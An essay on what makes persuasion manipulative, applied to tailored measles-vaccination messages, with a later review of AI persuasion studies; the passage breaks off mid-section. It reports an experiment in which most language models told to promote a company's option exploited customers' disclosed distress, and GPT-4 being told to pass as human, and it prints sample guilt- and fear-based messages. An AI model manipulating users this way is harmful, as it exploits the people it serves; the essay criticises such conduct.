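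The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that it isn't clear what people have to know about an influence for it not to be manipulative. He asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarettes must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that a rough understanding is enough. People can tell that health officials are trying to put them off smoking through information and disgust. The warnings would be manipulative if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce them so that smokers would drink instead.

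A more serious problem is that some manipulation seems perfectly open. In one of Anne Barnhill's examples, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes to New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues reply that a person in this position either cannot resist, and has been coerced, or can resist, and has acted on bad reasons. That saves the definition but seems too quick. The daughter still had every option she started with, which makes "coercion" a strange word for it, and "bad reasons" leaves out her father's role.

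Klenk (2021) adds in *(Online) manipulation* that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices it. A salesman who plays on a customer's vanity would then be a manipulator only if the customer didn't notice. Klenk worries that this requirement puts the burden on victims and would lead governments to educate the public rather than restrain the people who exploit it.

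Susser and colleagues partly answer this with the idea of a manipulative practice, a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. They would judge the salesman's strategy by its concealment, targeting and use of weaknesses, whether or not it worked on a particular customer. This covers the case of the lucky customer, but not that of the openly manipulative father.

### Indifference to reasons

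In 1995, Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", and concluded that manipulators offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. Gorin accepts this description but rejects her conclusion, because manipulators who care only whether a reason works will use a good one when it works best.

Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A person acts manipulatively towards someone else if and only if they aim, by some method, to get the other person to do, think or feel something, and disregard whether that method reveals to the other person whatever reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it. A typical manipulator would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons at all.

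On this account, the officials with the sound argument are manipulating parents, since they would have sent a bad argument if it had worked. So is the nurse, unless she thinks her compliments will help the father see why the vaccine matters. The frightening advert is manipulative if the ministry picked it because it tested well rather than to show parents what measles does. The default appointment is manipulative if the clinic chose it simply because people tend not to cancel things. Klenk accepts that those who design such choices may care a great deal about whether people have good reasons to go along with them, but they don't use the design to point those reasons out.

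This account explains why open guilt trips and hidden tricks both seem manipulative, but it also covers a great deal of everyday influence. It implies that parents manipulate a toddler when they distract her, and that most shops manipulate their customers. Klenk replies that "manipulation" need not be a term of criticism, so we can call these influences manipulative and then ask which of them are wrong. That is consistent, but anyone who wanted the word to pick out wrongful influence still has to explain what makes an influence wrong.

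The definition doesn't require influencers to want what is good for people. Klenk says that a marketer who puts up a poster listing a medicine's real benefits needn't care about the readers' own aims to avoid manipulating them. The test is why the marketer chose that way of influencing them. Likewise, a health ministry can want more vaccinations solely to meet a target without manipulating parents, but it must care whether its message shows them a reason to vaccinate.

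As a fairly simple precaution, officials could discard every unsound or misleading draft before testing the rest for effect. They would still send whichever message worked best, but they would not have sent it if its argument had been bad. The parents would receive the same words either way, so an outsider could tell careful officials from careless ones only by looking at how they chose the message.

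In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk adds that to avoid being manipulative, a method of influence must actually reveal reasons, not just be chosen to do so. Read literally, this would make an honest official who wrote a confusing leaflet a manipulator, which seems wrong.

### Sunstein's looser test

In 2016, Sunstein defined an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. His *Manipulation* (2025) offers a new definition for the digital age. *You're Being Manipulated*, Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book, describes manipulation as trickery. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, Sunstein warns of influences that guide us "without giving us a fair shot at making deliberate choices". He wants a legal right against manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia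 of Philosophy, he doubts that any precise definition captures the everyday concept, but thinks an approximate one is good enough to identify the practices the law should address.

By the fair-shot standard, the sound argument is acceptable because it encourages parents to think. The advert is acceptable if it leaves them room to think. The father has a fair chance to see through the nurse's compliments and say no. The default appointment is acceptable if the letter is clear and cancelling is easy. If parents could cancel only by phoning during working hours, the clinic would be adding what Sunstein calls sludge: deliberate obstacles that discourage people from choosing something.

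Klenk objects to Sunstein's 2016 definition on the grounds that many harmless influences make no attempt to engage deliberation. Susser and colleagues focus on the word "sufficiently". Sunstein allows that manipulation might be justified to rescue a kidnapping victim. But if tricking the kidnapper is justified, the rescuers seem to have engaged his deliberation as much as they ought to have, so by Sunstein's definition they did not manipulate him. A "fair" shot may raise the same difficulty, because fairness is also a moral standard. This may not matter much for a lawmaker, since courts routinely apply words like "fair" and "reasonable".

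The verdicts compare as follows. Several are my own application of the definitions, and their defenders might contest them.

| Manipulation is influence that... | True but frightening advert | Open flattery | Default appointment | Sound argument chosen only for effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bypasses reason | No | No | Nearly, for parents who never think about it | No |
| subverts reason | If panic stops parents weighing the risks | If it clouds the father's judgement | If it exploits inattention | No |
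| aims at faulty beliefs, desires or emotions (Noggle, 1996) | If officials think the fear excessive | Not if the father sees through it | Probably not | No |
| is hidden (Susser and colleagues) | No | No | If parents don't realise they can cancel | If the source or purpose is hidden |
| disregards whether it reveals reasons (Klenk) | If officials don't care whether it informs | Yes | If chosen only because people rarely cancel | Yes |
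| denies a fair shot at deliberate choice (Sunstein) | If it leaves no room to think | Probably not | If cancelling is hard or unclear | No |

Under all of these accounts, an advert can be frightening without being manipulative. They differ most on the sound argument, where Klenk considers how officials chose the message and most of the others consider its effect on the parent.

Some philosophers take such disagreements as a sign that no definition will work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2025 book in which Shlomo Cohen argues that influences are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble operating a person like a mechanism, with no sharp boundary. Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics we should ask which feature of an influence prompted the complaint and whether that feature is objectionable. Barnhill's approach is probably better for a ministry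 reviewing a campaign, because the ministry can check and fix complaints like "it hides who sent it" and "it frightens people more than the facts justify" without settling the definition.

### Can software manipulate when nobody intends it?

Suppose the software that revises the measles messages overnight produces one warning anxious mothers that other parents at the nursery will blame them for an outbreak. No official wrote or asked for this message. The software kept it because it led to bookings.

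Under Noggle's 1996 definition, it is hard to say that anyone manipulated these mothers, because nobody tried to make them feel unwarranted guilt. Susser and colleagues also require intent. They argue that people expect some influences to escape their notice, but do not expect other people to meddle secretly in their decisions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to handle such cases. We could drop the requirement of intent, but then it would be hard to explain why bad weather that sours a voter's mood is not manipulation. We could keep the requirement and conclude that no manipulation took place, but that would reward officials for not checking what their systems do. Some philosophers say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is only "manipulation-like". Others ask whether the people who built the system took enough care.

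Human cases suggest that any requirement of intent should be weak. Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate by intending to get what they want and being reckless about how they get it. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives lavish presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and her giving seems manipulative even though she has no conscious plan to cause guilt.

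Officials who set software to maximise bookings and never check how it does so look a lot like Baron's reckless manipulator, because they intended the bookings and were careless about the method. Klenk's definition leads to much the same conclusion. So does the notion of a manipulative practice, since a reasonable official should expect a system rewarded only for bookings to get some of them by unpleasant means.

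In 2021 Klenk suggested that machines might be able to influence people only by manipulating them, because most machines could not understand causes, let alone reasons. That claim is much less convincing now that language models can explain an argument and point out its flaws. But a model that can give good reasons may not do so if its operators reward something else.

The message influences the mothers through guilt whether or not anyone planned it, so the ministry has reason to stop it as soon as it finds out. Who is to blame is a separate question, which depends on what officials knew or should have checked. An official who reads the log and leaves the message running can no longer say that nobody intended the effect.

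### Why is manipulation wrong?

Harm to the target cannot fully explain what makes an influence manipulative. If a ministry tricked parents into getting their children vaccinated, the families might be better off, but many of them would still have a complaint. Manipulators do often leave people poorer, more dependent or worse informed, and political manipulation can weaken democratic institutions. *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (Benn and Lazar, 2021) looks beyond harm to individuals and considers the power that automated systems concentrate.

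Susser and colleagues explain that complaint in terms of autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices for reasons one can endorse. A parent who discovers the trick learns that the decision was less her own than she had thought. Sarah Buss objects that manipulators usually leave the final choice to their targets, and that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, since courtship, for example, involves a good deal of it. Defenders of the autonomy account can reply that false beliefs and pressure make it harder for people to achieve their chosen aims, even when they still make the choice.

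Manipulation can also seem to protect autonomy. Suppose a woman has decided, after careful thought, to leave an abusive partner, and a friend manipulates her out of going back. The friend has helped her keep to her own decision. Yet it would have been better to help her without manipulation, and it is hard to explain why by considering only her overall autonomy. One reply is that the friend undermined her autonomy for a moment but strengthened it in the long run.

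Disrespect may explain more of this. On a view that goes back to Kant, manipulators treat a person as a device to operate rather than someone to reason with. In Massimo Renzo's subtler version, manipulators exploit people's own ability to respond to reasons, using it to serve the manipulators' ends. He thinks this applies even to well-meant manipulation, because the manipulator has decided which of the target's goals will prevail. Disrespect would also explain why the parents in the vaccination trick could be grateful for the result and resent the method.

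Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is a distinct kind of wrong. She argues that when it is wrong, it is wrong because it violates some other right. If so, a government could ask whether it had lied or misused private information, without having to define manipulation. But her view requires every wrongful case to violate an independent right, and it is not obvious which right a father violates when he guilt-trips his daughter into giving up a holiday.

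Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong on balance. If an interrogator can find a hidden bomb only by manipulating the terrorist who planted it, most people would want the interrogator to go ahead. Many would say that manipulation always counts against an action but can be outweighed, so the interrogator should still prefer an honest method if one would work. Baron's more flexible view is that there is a presumption against manipulation that is sometimes outweighed and sometimes disappears entirely, as it plausibly does for a feint in football.

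Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because people constantly use small non-rational influences to put one another at ease. He defines manipulation broadly enough to include these influences, so he disagrees with the others partly about what the word means.

Gorin also thinks that some manipulation is not wrong. His example is a doctor who words a choice so that a severely depressed patient makes the decision she would endorse when well. He considers this acceptable because the patient is not sufficiently responsive to reasons at the time, and because the doctor is steering her towards something she has good reason to do by her own standards. Government officials could easily persuade themselves that they had met both conditions. If they find parents' fears exasperating, for example, they may decide that the parents are beyond reasoning with, when nobody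 has yet answered the parents' questions.

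## When does knowing an audience become exploiting it?

The health ministry in the measles example knows which parents live two hours from a clinic, which fear side effects and which distrust officials. Whether it exploits them depends more on how it uses this knowledge than on how much it knows.

Knowing an audience can make a message relevant and easy to follow. Families far from a clinic get bus times, and people who read Somali get a leaflet in Somali. FEPS, a Brussels think tank, gives the political example of a nurse who may learn more from an advert about work pressure in hospitals than from one about inflation. Benn and Lazar call this kind of matching "targeting the product", and distinguish it from choosing the method of persuasion that a person seems least able to resist.

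The ministry can also choose which true reasons to give. There may be a dozen good reasons to vaccinate a child, and a text message has room for two. A good nurse chooses the two that answer the parent's question. But the ministry can also choose reasons that hide things, for instance by replying to a question about side effects with facts about outbreaks. A useful test is whether the parent would think the missing facts mattered.

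The ministry can instead look for whatever makes a parent least likely to resist, such as guilt, tiredness at a certain hour, or the name of someone she trusts, even if it has nothing to do with measles. A nurse who knows that a parent fears side effects can answer her question about them, but a less scrupulous official can use the same fear to pressure her. An inspector who saw only the ministry's data could not tell which use the ministry intended.

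### Two messages for each group

Each pair of messages below goes to the same parents and has the same aim, to get their child vaccinated. The ministry wrote all six messages, including the one with another signature.

| Parents who... | Acceptable | Exploitative |
|---|---|---|
| cannot reach a clinic | "Free measles vaccines at Hill Road School, Saturday 10 to 4. A bus leaves Market Square at 9.30, and your other children are welcome. If Saturday is no good, ring us and we'll find another day. Ministry of Health" | "Every other child in Lena's nursery class has had the measles vaccine. Their parents work too. Don't let Lena be the one who gets ill. Ministry of Health" |
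| fear side effects | "Sore arms and rashes happen. Brain inflammation follows about 1 dose in 3 million, against 1 in 1,000 cases of measles, which is spreading here now. A nurse will talk it through on this number, whether or not you book. Ministry of Health" | Sent at 11 p.m.: "Still awake? Picture your son on a ventilator, and the doctor asking why he never had his vaccine. Book tonight. Tomorrow may be too late. Ministry of Health" |
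| distrust the ministry | "You may have good reasons not to take our word for it. Here are studies from six countries, and who paid for each. Dr Yusuf will answer questions at the community hall on Thursday. We are paying for the hall but not for her. Ministry of Health" | "The government has never cared about our children, so we have to protect them ourselves. Get them the measles vaccine while you still can. Eastside Mothers" |

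For parents who cannot reach a clinic, an acceptable message removes an obstacle. An exploitative message may be entirely true, but it plays on the guilt of a mother whose shifts clash with the clinic's opening hours without giving her a way to get there, so she may well feel worse and still not come.

The ministry has to know what parents fear before it can answer them. *Perspectives on the Measles, Mumps and Rubella Vaccination among Somali Mothers*, a study in Stockholm, found that the mothers' greatest fear was that their child might stop speaking. They suspected the vaccine partly because children get it at about the age when they learn to talk. A nurse who knows this can explain the coincidence. *Exploring nurses' experiences of a tailored intervention to increase MMR vaccine acceptance* reports that seminars made Stockholm nurses more confident about discussing autism, and that materials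 written for these families helped the conversations. The late-night message also uses knowledge about a parent, in this case that she has a vivid imagination, but it gives her something new to fear instead of answering her concerns.

In the honest message to the third group, the ministry acknowledges that parents' distrust may be reasonable and gives them ways to check the facts. The "Eastside Mothers" message deepens that distrust in order to use it. Parents who found out who wrote it would have a good new reason to doubt the ministry.

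### Is all good communication tailored?

A defender of the ministry might say that none of this is new. Aristotle told speakers to suit their speeches to their listeners, and doctors and teachers do it all day. Thaler and Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge*, make a similar point about influence in general. According to Hansen and Jespersen's *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, Thaler and Sunstein consider opposition to nudges a non-starter because the setting of a decision always influences people.

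The objection is right about tailoring itself, and communication that ignores its audience can fail badly. In one Minnesota county, first-dose measles coverage among two-year-old Somali children fell from over 90% to 54% by 2011, as *Measles Outbreak — Minnesota April–May 2017* records, because parents had come to believe that the vaccine caused autism. Videos and handouts didn't help much. Officials made more progress when they hired Somali health workers and held small conversations, according to Marcus's *A Nursing Approach to the Largest Measles Outbreak in Recent U.S. History*.

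The measles outbreak in Marcus's title took place in New York in 2018 and 2019. It centred on ultra-Orthodox Jewish communities, where many families avoid secular media and rely on their own magazines and telephone conferences. Two groups tailored their messages to this audience. One of them, an anonymously led group called PEACH, published a glossy handbook for Orthodox parents. According to MediaWell's *Brooklyn measles outbreak*, the handbook disputed the dangers of measles and likened the government's promotion of vaccines to Nazi medical atrocities, a comparison that Jewish readers would feel especially strongly.

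Orthodox Jewish nurses, Marcus among them, replied with a magazine for the same readers. They wrote it at the reading level of a 13-year-old, cited a source for every statement, and held women-only vaccine fairs to respect local custom. In a shortened edition, the EMES Initiative's *A Slice of PIE* (2019), they printed their names, listed the vaccine's possible side effects, including seizures and severe allergic reactions, and invited questions. Marcus is describing her own project, and her evidence that it worked is mostly anecdotal, but the comparison doesn't depend on which magazine persuaded more people. Both groups tailored their material thoroughly, so tailoring can't be what was wrong with the handbook.

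Some influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse every kind. A casino has to have some interior, but owners who leave out the clocks do so by choice.

Unlike a patient, who can watch a doctor adjust her advice and tell her when she has misjudged him, a parent who receives an automatically tailored text usually doesn't know that the family next door got a different one. Benn and Lazar think people who knew the messages varied might resist them, especially if the versions conflicted.

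### Testing the markers

If tailoring isn't the fault, something else must distinguish the two columns of messages. Six features are plausible markers of exploitation. A marker is necessary if every exploitative message has it, and sufficient if every message that has it is exploitative. A marker that is neither can still be evidence of exploitation.

#### Use of a vulnerability

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a rule for judging a single message. They had 15 language models act as customer assistants for invented companies. They recorded which of two options each model recommended, then told it to promote the other. Some customers disclosed a difficulty, such as anxiety or lack of money, and matched customers said the opposite. A reply counted as exploitative if at least one sentence used the disclosed situation as a reason, or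 as pressure, to take the company's option, decide now or stop asking other people. A reply that only expressed sympathy did not count.

Fourteen of the models promoted the company's option, and 12 of them did so by using distress or money trouble that the customer had disclosed. One wrote to an airline customer that, with money so tight, she should take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. In another version of the instructions, the researchers offered the model points for success and told it to reason about what the customer believed, wanted and feared, which is a small-scale form of audience analysis. With those instructions, the nine open models promoted the company's option in 69% of replies, compared with 54% when the researchers only stated the goal, though the points may explain some of the difference.

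The rule works well in this experiment because the company's option was always one the model would not have recommended on its own. Elsewhere it would flag acceptable messages too. "Money is tight, so take the free bus" uses a parent's situation as a reason, but it is a good reason. Even pressure can be acceptable. A firefighter who shouts at someone frozen with panic uses the panic to make them obey, and that person will probably be glad of it.

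A politician can also exploit a voter without using a vulnerability, for example by deceiving someone who is calm and well informed. Pressing on a vulnerability is strong evidence of exploitation but not proof, and spotting it takes some judgement. Jiang and colleagues' two human annotators agreed less often about which replies exploited the customer than about which promoted the company's option.

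#### The publicity test

The ministry passes the publicity test if it could openly defend both its influence and its method to the people it influences. In 1795, Kant proposed a version in which a political action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that Kant's test is purely negative, so an action that passes may still be wrong for some other reason.

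The entry gives a counterexample to each half of the test. Police cannot announce the date of a raid on the mafia without ruining it, yet the raid isn't unjust. We can handle this case by applying the test to the general rule, since the police can openly say that they sometimes raid criminals without warning. Similarly, the ministry can tell parents that it tests messages at random without telling each parent which version she got.

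The other counterexample is a ruler who can announce anything because nobody can resist him. A popular ministry may be in a similar position. If most voters dislike a minority, they might cheer a campaign that shames parents from that minority. The ministry should therefore imagine defending the message to the people who receive it, not to the majority. This also protects good messages that the majority would dislike, such as a discreet offer of HIV tests to gay men in a hostile town.

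Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, rejected the test. He thought that some actions could be right only if they stayed secret, and that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret. A ministry could use the same reasoning to justify a small exaggeration that would save lives as long as no parent found out. This assumes that the secret will last and that officials have judged the risks correctly, and parents cannot check either assumption. The philosopher David Luban takes a more practical approach, suggesting that officials who expect real publicity are more likely to make policies that can survive it. A ministry could follow his advice by publishing its messages and its rules for choosing recipients.

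A message that fails the test, because its sender could not defend it to the recipients, is almost always exploitative. To defend the late-night message, the ministry would have to tell the mother, "We wrote at eleven because your chats with us show that you are most anxious then." A message that passes can still be exploitative, because some exploiters have no shame and some audiences have learned to put up with them.

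#### Consistency between groups

In an example from FEPS, a party promises students that it will pay for education by cutting pensions and promises pensioners the opposite, and neither group sees the other's advert. *Microtargeting People as a Mere Means* (Jongepier and Wieland 2022, in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*) describes a subtler version called the "chameleon effect". A politician tells one voter about his plan to limit immigration and another about his plan to fight discrimination against immigrants. Both plans may be real, but each voter gets a false idea of what the politician cares about most.

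The ministry can give parents different advice and still be consistent if all of it follows from the same facts. It should tell most parents to vaccinate, but tell the parents of a child who is allergic to the antibiotic neomycin, which the vaccine contains, not to. Messages are inconsistent when they cannot all be true or the ministry cannot keep all the promises in them. Even then, the cause may be an honest mistake or new guidance that reached one group first, so inconsistency is only evidence of exploitation. Exploitation doesn't require inconsistency either, because a ministry can send the same cruel message to everyone. But inconsistency is unusually easy to check for if the ministry puts every version on one public page.

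#### Disclosure of the source and of the reason for contact

Hiding a message's source from its recipient is strong evidence of exploitation, but it isn't sufficient. A women's refuge, for example, may disguise a text to a woman as a shop's advert so that her violent partner ignores it. The refuge is hiding from the partner, and the woman can find out who sent the text.

The New York nurses are a less clear case. Marcus says the city's health department asked for the shortened magazine so it could go out quickly. The nurses don't mention this request in their opening letter. They had already planned the magazine and written its content, so their case is nothing like the "Eastside Mothers" message. But readers who distrusted the government might have wanted to know about the request, and the nurses could have disclosed it in one sentence.

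People may also want to know why they received a message. Benn and Lazar point out that "because of your browser history" is a poor explanation if the real reason is that someone's frequent use of smart scales suggests they are dieting. The ministry can easily write, "Our register shows no second dose for your son," but would find it much harder to write, "You asked our chatbot about fevers four times last night." Yet a full explanation can do harm, for example by revealing an illness to whoever picks up the phone. A missing explanation is therefore weak evidence of exploitation, much weaker than a refusal to give one on request.

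Disclosure doesn't rule out manipulation either, since the guilt-inducing text about Lena carries the ministry's name. Jongepier and Wieland make the same point about consent, which people often give online without reading anything. They imagine a firm that profiles voters to elect a fascist, and a man, Frank, who freely agrees to it. They think the firm still used Frank merely as a tool, because it would have gone ahead even if he had refused.

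#### Truth of the overall impression

A message can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Even the nurses' figures could mislead some parents. They compare brain inflammation in 1 of every 1,000 measles cases with 1 in 3 million after the vaccine. But the measles figure applies only to children who catch the disease, whereas the vaccine figure applies to every child who is vaccinated. Where there is no measles, the comparison would make the vaccine look more urgent than it is. The comparison was fair enough in Brooklyn in 2019, because measles was spreading there and infects up to 90% of the people exposed to it who are not immune. The ministry's message to fearful parents therefore has to say that measles is spreading locally.

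A message can create a false impression without exploiting anyone, since an honest official may oversimplify or get a number wrong. If officials create the impression on purpose, they are deceiving people, which is wrong whether or not we call it exploitation. Exploitation doesn't require a false impression either. A man who knows that his recently widowed neighbour can't bear to disappoint anyone can exploit that to get a loan from her, even if he asks politely and truthfully.

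#### Room to reflect and refuse

A message that rushes people is suspicious when the facts don't require hurry. Telling a parent to "book tonight" leaves little time to think, but so does ordering people to leave a flood plain within the hour, and nobody should soften that order to encourage reflection.

Slow campaigns can exploit people too. FEPS imagines a nurse who sees a series of unremarkable articles about burnout, and later an advert from a party that promises to relieve her workload. She has weeks to reflect, but doesn't know that somebody arranged the articles. The room people have to reflect or refuse is therefore only evidence of whether a campaign exploits them. An unsubscribe link, for example, is weak evidence that it doesn't if the ministry moves parents who use the link to another list.

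#### Using the markers together

None of the six criteria is both necessary and sufficient. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) doubts that philosophers can find any that are, at least for social media. Graff suggests that online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. This test is useful for judging software that nobody told to exploit anyone, but it doesn't help officials much in deciding how to word a text.

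The publicity test is probably the most useful of the six, because the others mostly list what the ministry would have to admit. The three exploitative messages compare as follows:

| Marker | Guilt over Lena | Late-night warning | "Eastside Mothers" | Value as a marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses on a vulnerability | Yes, guilt | Yes, anxiety | Yes, distrust | Strong evidence |
| Fails the publicity test | Probably | Yes | Yes | Close to sufficient |
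| Contradicts what others hear | No | No | Yes | Evidence |
| Hides the source or the reason for contact | Reason only | Reason only | Both | Strong evidence for the source, weak for the reason |
| Leaves a false impression | Yes, that she could easily come | Yes, about the likely danger | Yes, about who is speaking | Evidence, and wrong if deliberate |
| Leaves no room to refuse | No | Yes | No | Evidence |

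A reviewer who looked only for lies or hidden senders might let the message about Lena through.

### Is the real problem larger than any message?

Even if all 150 versions of the ministry's message passed, Benn and Lazar would still object. They write about "Automated Influence", the use of AI, mainly by technology companies, to gather and analyse people's data and then target them to change their behaviour. They separate interactional objections, which concern what one party does to another, from structural ones, which concern the distribution of power, knowledge and resources that all the interactions together produce. They consider privacy, exploitation and manipulation, and argue that the structural objection is the stronger one in each case.

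On privacy, they doubt that people have a strong individual claim to sole control over ordinary data produced jointly with a website. Withholding the data may not protect anyone. A company can train a model on perhaps a fifth of the population and then infer sensitive facts about everyone else from details they can't avoid giving. Because one person's refusal changes very little, they think societies have to decide collectively how companies may use data.

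Their argument about exploitation is similar. One person's data is worth almost nothing, so free online services look like a fair exchange for it. They compare users to millions of people who each own a piece of a priceless jigsaw, many of them duplicates. No single seller loses much, but if the owners could have acted together, they would have demanded a share of the wealth and some control over the picture.

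They argue that a targeted advert rarely changes what any particular person does, and that little is usually at stake for that person. But across a population, a shift of a fraction of a percentage point can decide an election. They call this "stochastic manipulation". It gives a few people power over many, and even the suspicion of it can stop citizens from taking one another's opinions seriously.

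The claim that the individual wrongs are minor depends on three premises, all weaker for government messages than for adverts. One is that the effect on each person is small. Benn and Lazar rely on pre-2021 research on adverts, and a conversation may affect people differently. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI advisers with a hidden goal increased people's odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold.

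Another premise is that the stakes are low. That is fair for buying shampoo or casting a single vote, which almost never decides an election, but a vaccination or an asylum claim can matter enormously to one family. Benn and Lazar reply that advertising sways people less when more is at stake. Perhaps it does, but a frightened parent late at night is unlikely to weigh a message the way a careful shopper would.

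Benn and Lazar also hold that an attempt to manipulate someone is less wrong if it is unlikely to succeed, because it shows less disrespect. Otherwise, they argue, everyone unmoved by a hopeless campaign would have almost as serious a complaint as someone a manipulator was nearly certain to control. That seems right for a clumsy salesman with one customer. But a ministry that texts a million parents and expects 1% to give in expects to succeed with 10,000 of them, even if it doesn't yet know which ones. Benn and Lazar accept that manipulation damages the autonomy of those 10,000 just as much as if success had been certain.

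So the individual complaints against a government can be more serious than Benn and Lazar's argument suggests. Their structural objection still holds, because it doesn't depend on the individual wrongs being small. A ministry that knows a good deal about every household and can write to each one privately has a power that the households can't easily see or resist together, even if all its messages are honest. Their claim about distrust between citizens is also plausible, though they support it mainly with a thought experiment about humanoid robots hidden in the population.

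They say that giving national governments the same access would be the only option less attractive than leaving this power with the technology companies, since states already have so much power over people. That is a reason for a country to limit what its ministries may build, but it doesn't help an official choose which of two texts to send, so she still needs the markers.

### A true story that helps

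The hardest case for the markers is an emotional appeal that is true and good for the person who receives it. Suppose a mother whose unvaccinated son died of measles agrees to tell her story in a ministry film. Nobody exaggerates, the ministry puts its name on the film, and some children will live because their parents watched it.

There is a good case for showing the film. Graff explains that, in Noggle's account, an emotion is appropriate if it helps a person attend to the relevant facts, and the film could do that for parents who have never seen measles. Measles is a real danger. WHO's *Historic low in measles deaths, but immunization gaps threaten progress* (2026) puts measles deaths in 2025 at about 72,000 worldwide. The United States has had more than 5,400 cases this year and lost its measles elimination status in November, according to The Straits Times' *WHO sounds alarm as measles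 fight falters* (2026).

But one story can't show how often such things happen. Opponents of vaccines also rely on moving stories, and Marcus describes parents' accounts of vaccine damage with thousands of views. Many of those accounts are wrong about the cause. Suppose, though, that a campaigner films a child who really did have a severe allergic reaction to the vaccine. If the ministry thinks that film would mislead parents about the odds, it has to hold its own film to the same standard. The ministry's film should say that measles kills one or two of every 1,000 children who catch it, and should also say how likely a child in that district is to catch it.

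The good result doesn't rule out exploitation either. Jongepier and Wieland imagine someone who gets your money with a false promise and gives all of it to a charity you love. They think he has still used you. The ministry's film makes no false promise, but officials can misuse a true story. Suppose tests show that the film produces the most bookings among parents who have just lost a relative, and the ministry's software starts sending it to them in the week after the funeral. The film is still true and still protects their children, but few officials would want to explain the timing to those parents. The ministry could instead show the film to all parents, or offer it to anyone who asks what measles is like, and it should accept that this would probably lead to fewer bookings.

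## Does tailoring make AI messages more persuasive?

The late-night text and the film sent after a funeral are worrying partly because we assume such messages work. If a model given a parent's age, politics and fears persuades her no better than one given no information about her, the ministry gains little by profiling her.

To test whether tailoring makes AI messages more persuasive, researchers can have one model write to two randomly chosen groups, give it facts about the people in only one of them, and compare how far each group's opinions move. Some of the best-known results come from other comparisons, such as a model against a human, or a message that suits its reader against one meant for the opposite sort of person. Those comparisons can show large effects even if tailoring adds nothing.

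### Matching adverts to personality

Psychologists had some reason to expect tailoring to help. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, cite a review of 702 experimental tests in which matching a message to its audience had a small average benefit (a correlation of 0.17). These Bristol researchers had ChatGPT rewrite Facebook adverts for people high or low in openness to experience. About 800 British participants rated ten of the rewritten adverts and gave slightly higher marks to those that fitted their own openness. The effect was less than half as large as the researchers had found with real political adverts.

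Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter at scale. In their simulation, going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match moved another 2,490 people in every 100,000 past the middle of the rating scale. But someone can rate an advert highly without changing their mind. The researchers defend their use of ratings with a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated loosely, at 0.41, with people's attitudes or intentions.

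*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports larger effects from seven experiments with 1,788 people in total. In one, GPT-3 wrote an iPhone advert for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for "someone who is reserved and quiet". It wrote similar pairs for three other traits, and 471 participants said which advert in each pair they found more effective. Extraverts leaned towards the extravert's advert, and people high in openness or conscientiousness also preferred the adverts meant for them, but agreeable people did not. The preferences persisted even when the researchers told participants that an AI had aimed the adverts at different personalities.

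The weakness is that participants chose between an advert meant for their own personality and one meant for the opposite personality. An introvert who chose the quiet advert may simply have disliked the noisy one. A plain advert for everybody might have been more persuasive than either.

### Adding a generic message

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, compared tailored messages with generic ones. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote most of them an argument of about 200 words on one of four issues, such as support for NATO. Some arguments used between one and nine of the reader's own facts, some used wrong facts about the reader, and others were generic. A control group read nothing.

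Compared with the control group, the generic message raised support for its position by 6.20 percentage points, the tailored message by 4.83 and the wrongly tailored message by 3.12. The overall gap between the generic and tailored messages could be due to chance, but the tailored message was clearly less persuasive on two of the four issues. For sanctions on China, it raised support by 7.29 points, compared with 11.94 for the generic message. Messages that used nine facts were no more persuasive than messages that used one.

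The instructions also gave tailoring some unfair help by telling GPT-4 to pass as human and to hide from readers that it knew anything about them, because voters dislike microtargeting. A ministry that did this would fail the publicity test and, on these results, gain nothing.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing opinion in one of four ways: a generic message, a message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs, a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly, or a six-turn "motivational interview", which asks people to find their own reasons to change.

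Most of these moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about two points, so tailoring may have helped a little but probably not much. A far larger study of 19 models similarly found that tailoring added less than one percentage point.

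### What did the 81.2% measure?

The most often cited figure for the power of tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 Americans debated online for about ten minutes, each arguing a randomly assigned side of a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person's opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, and in half of the conditions the opponent could see that person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

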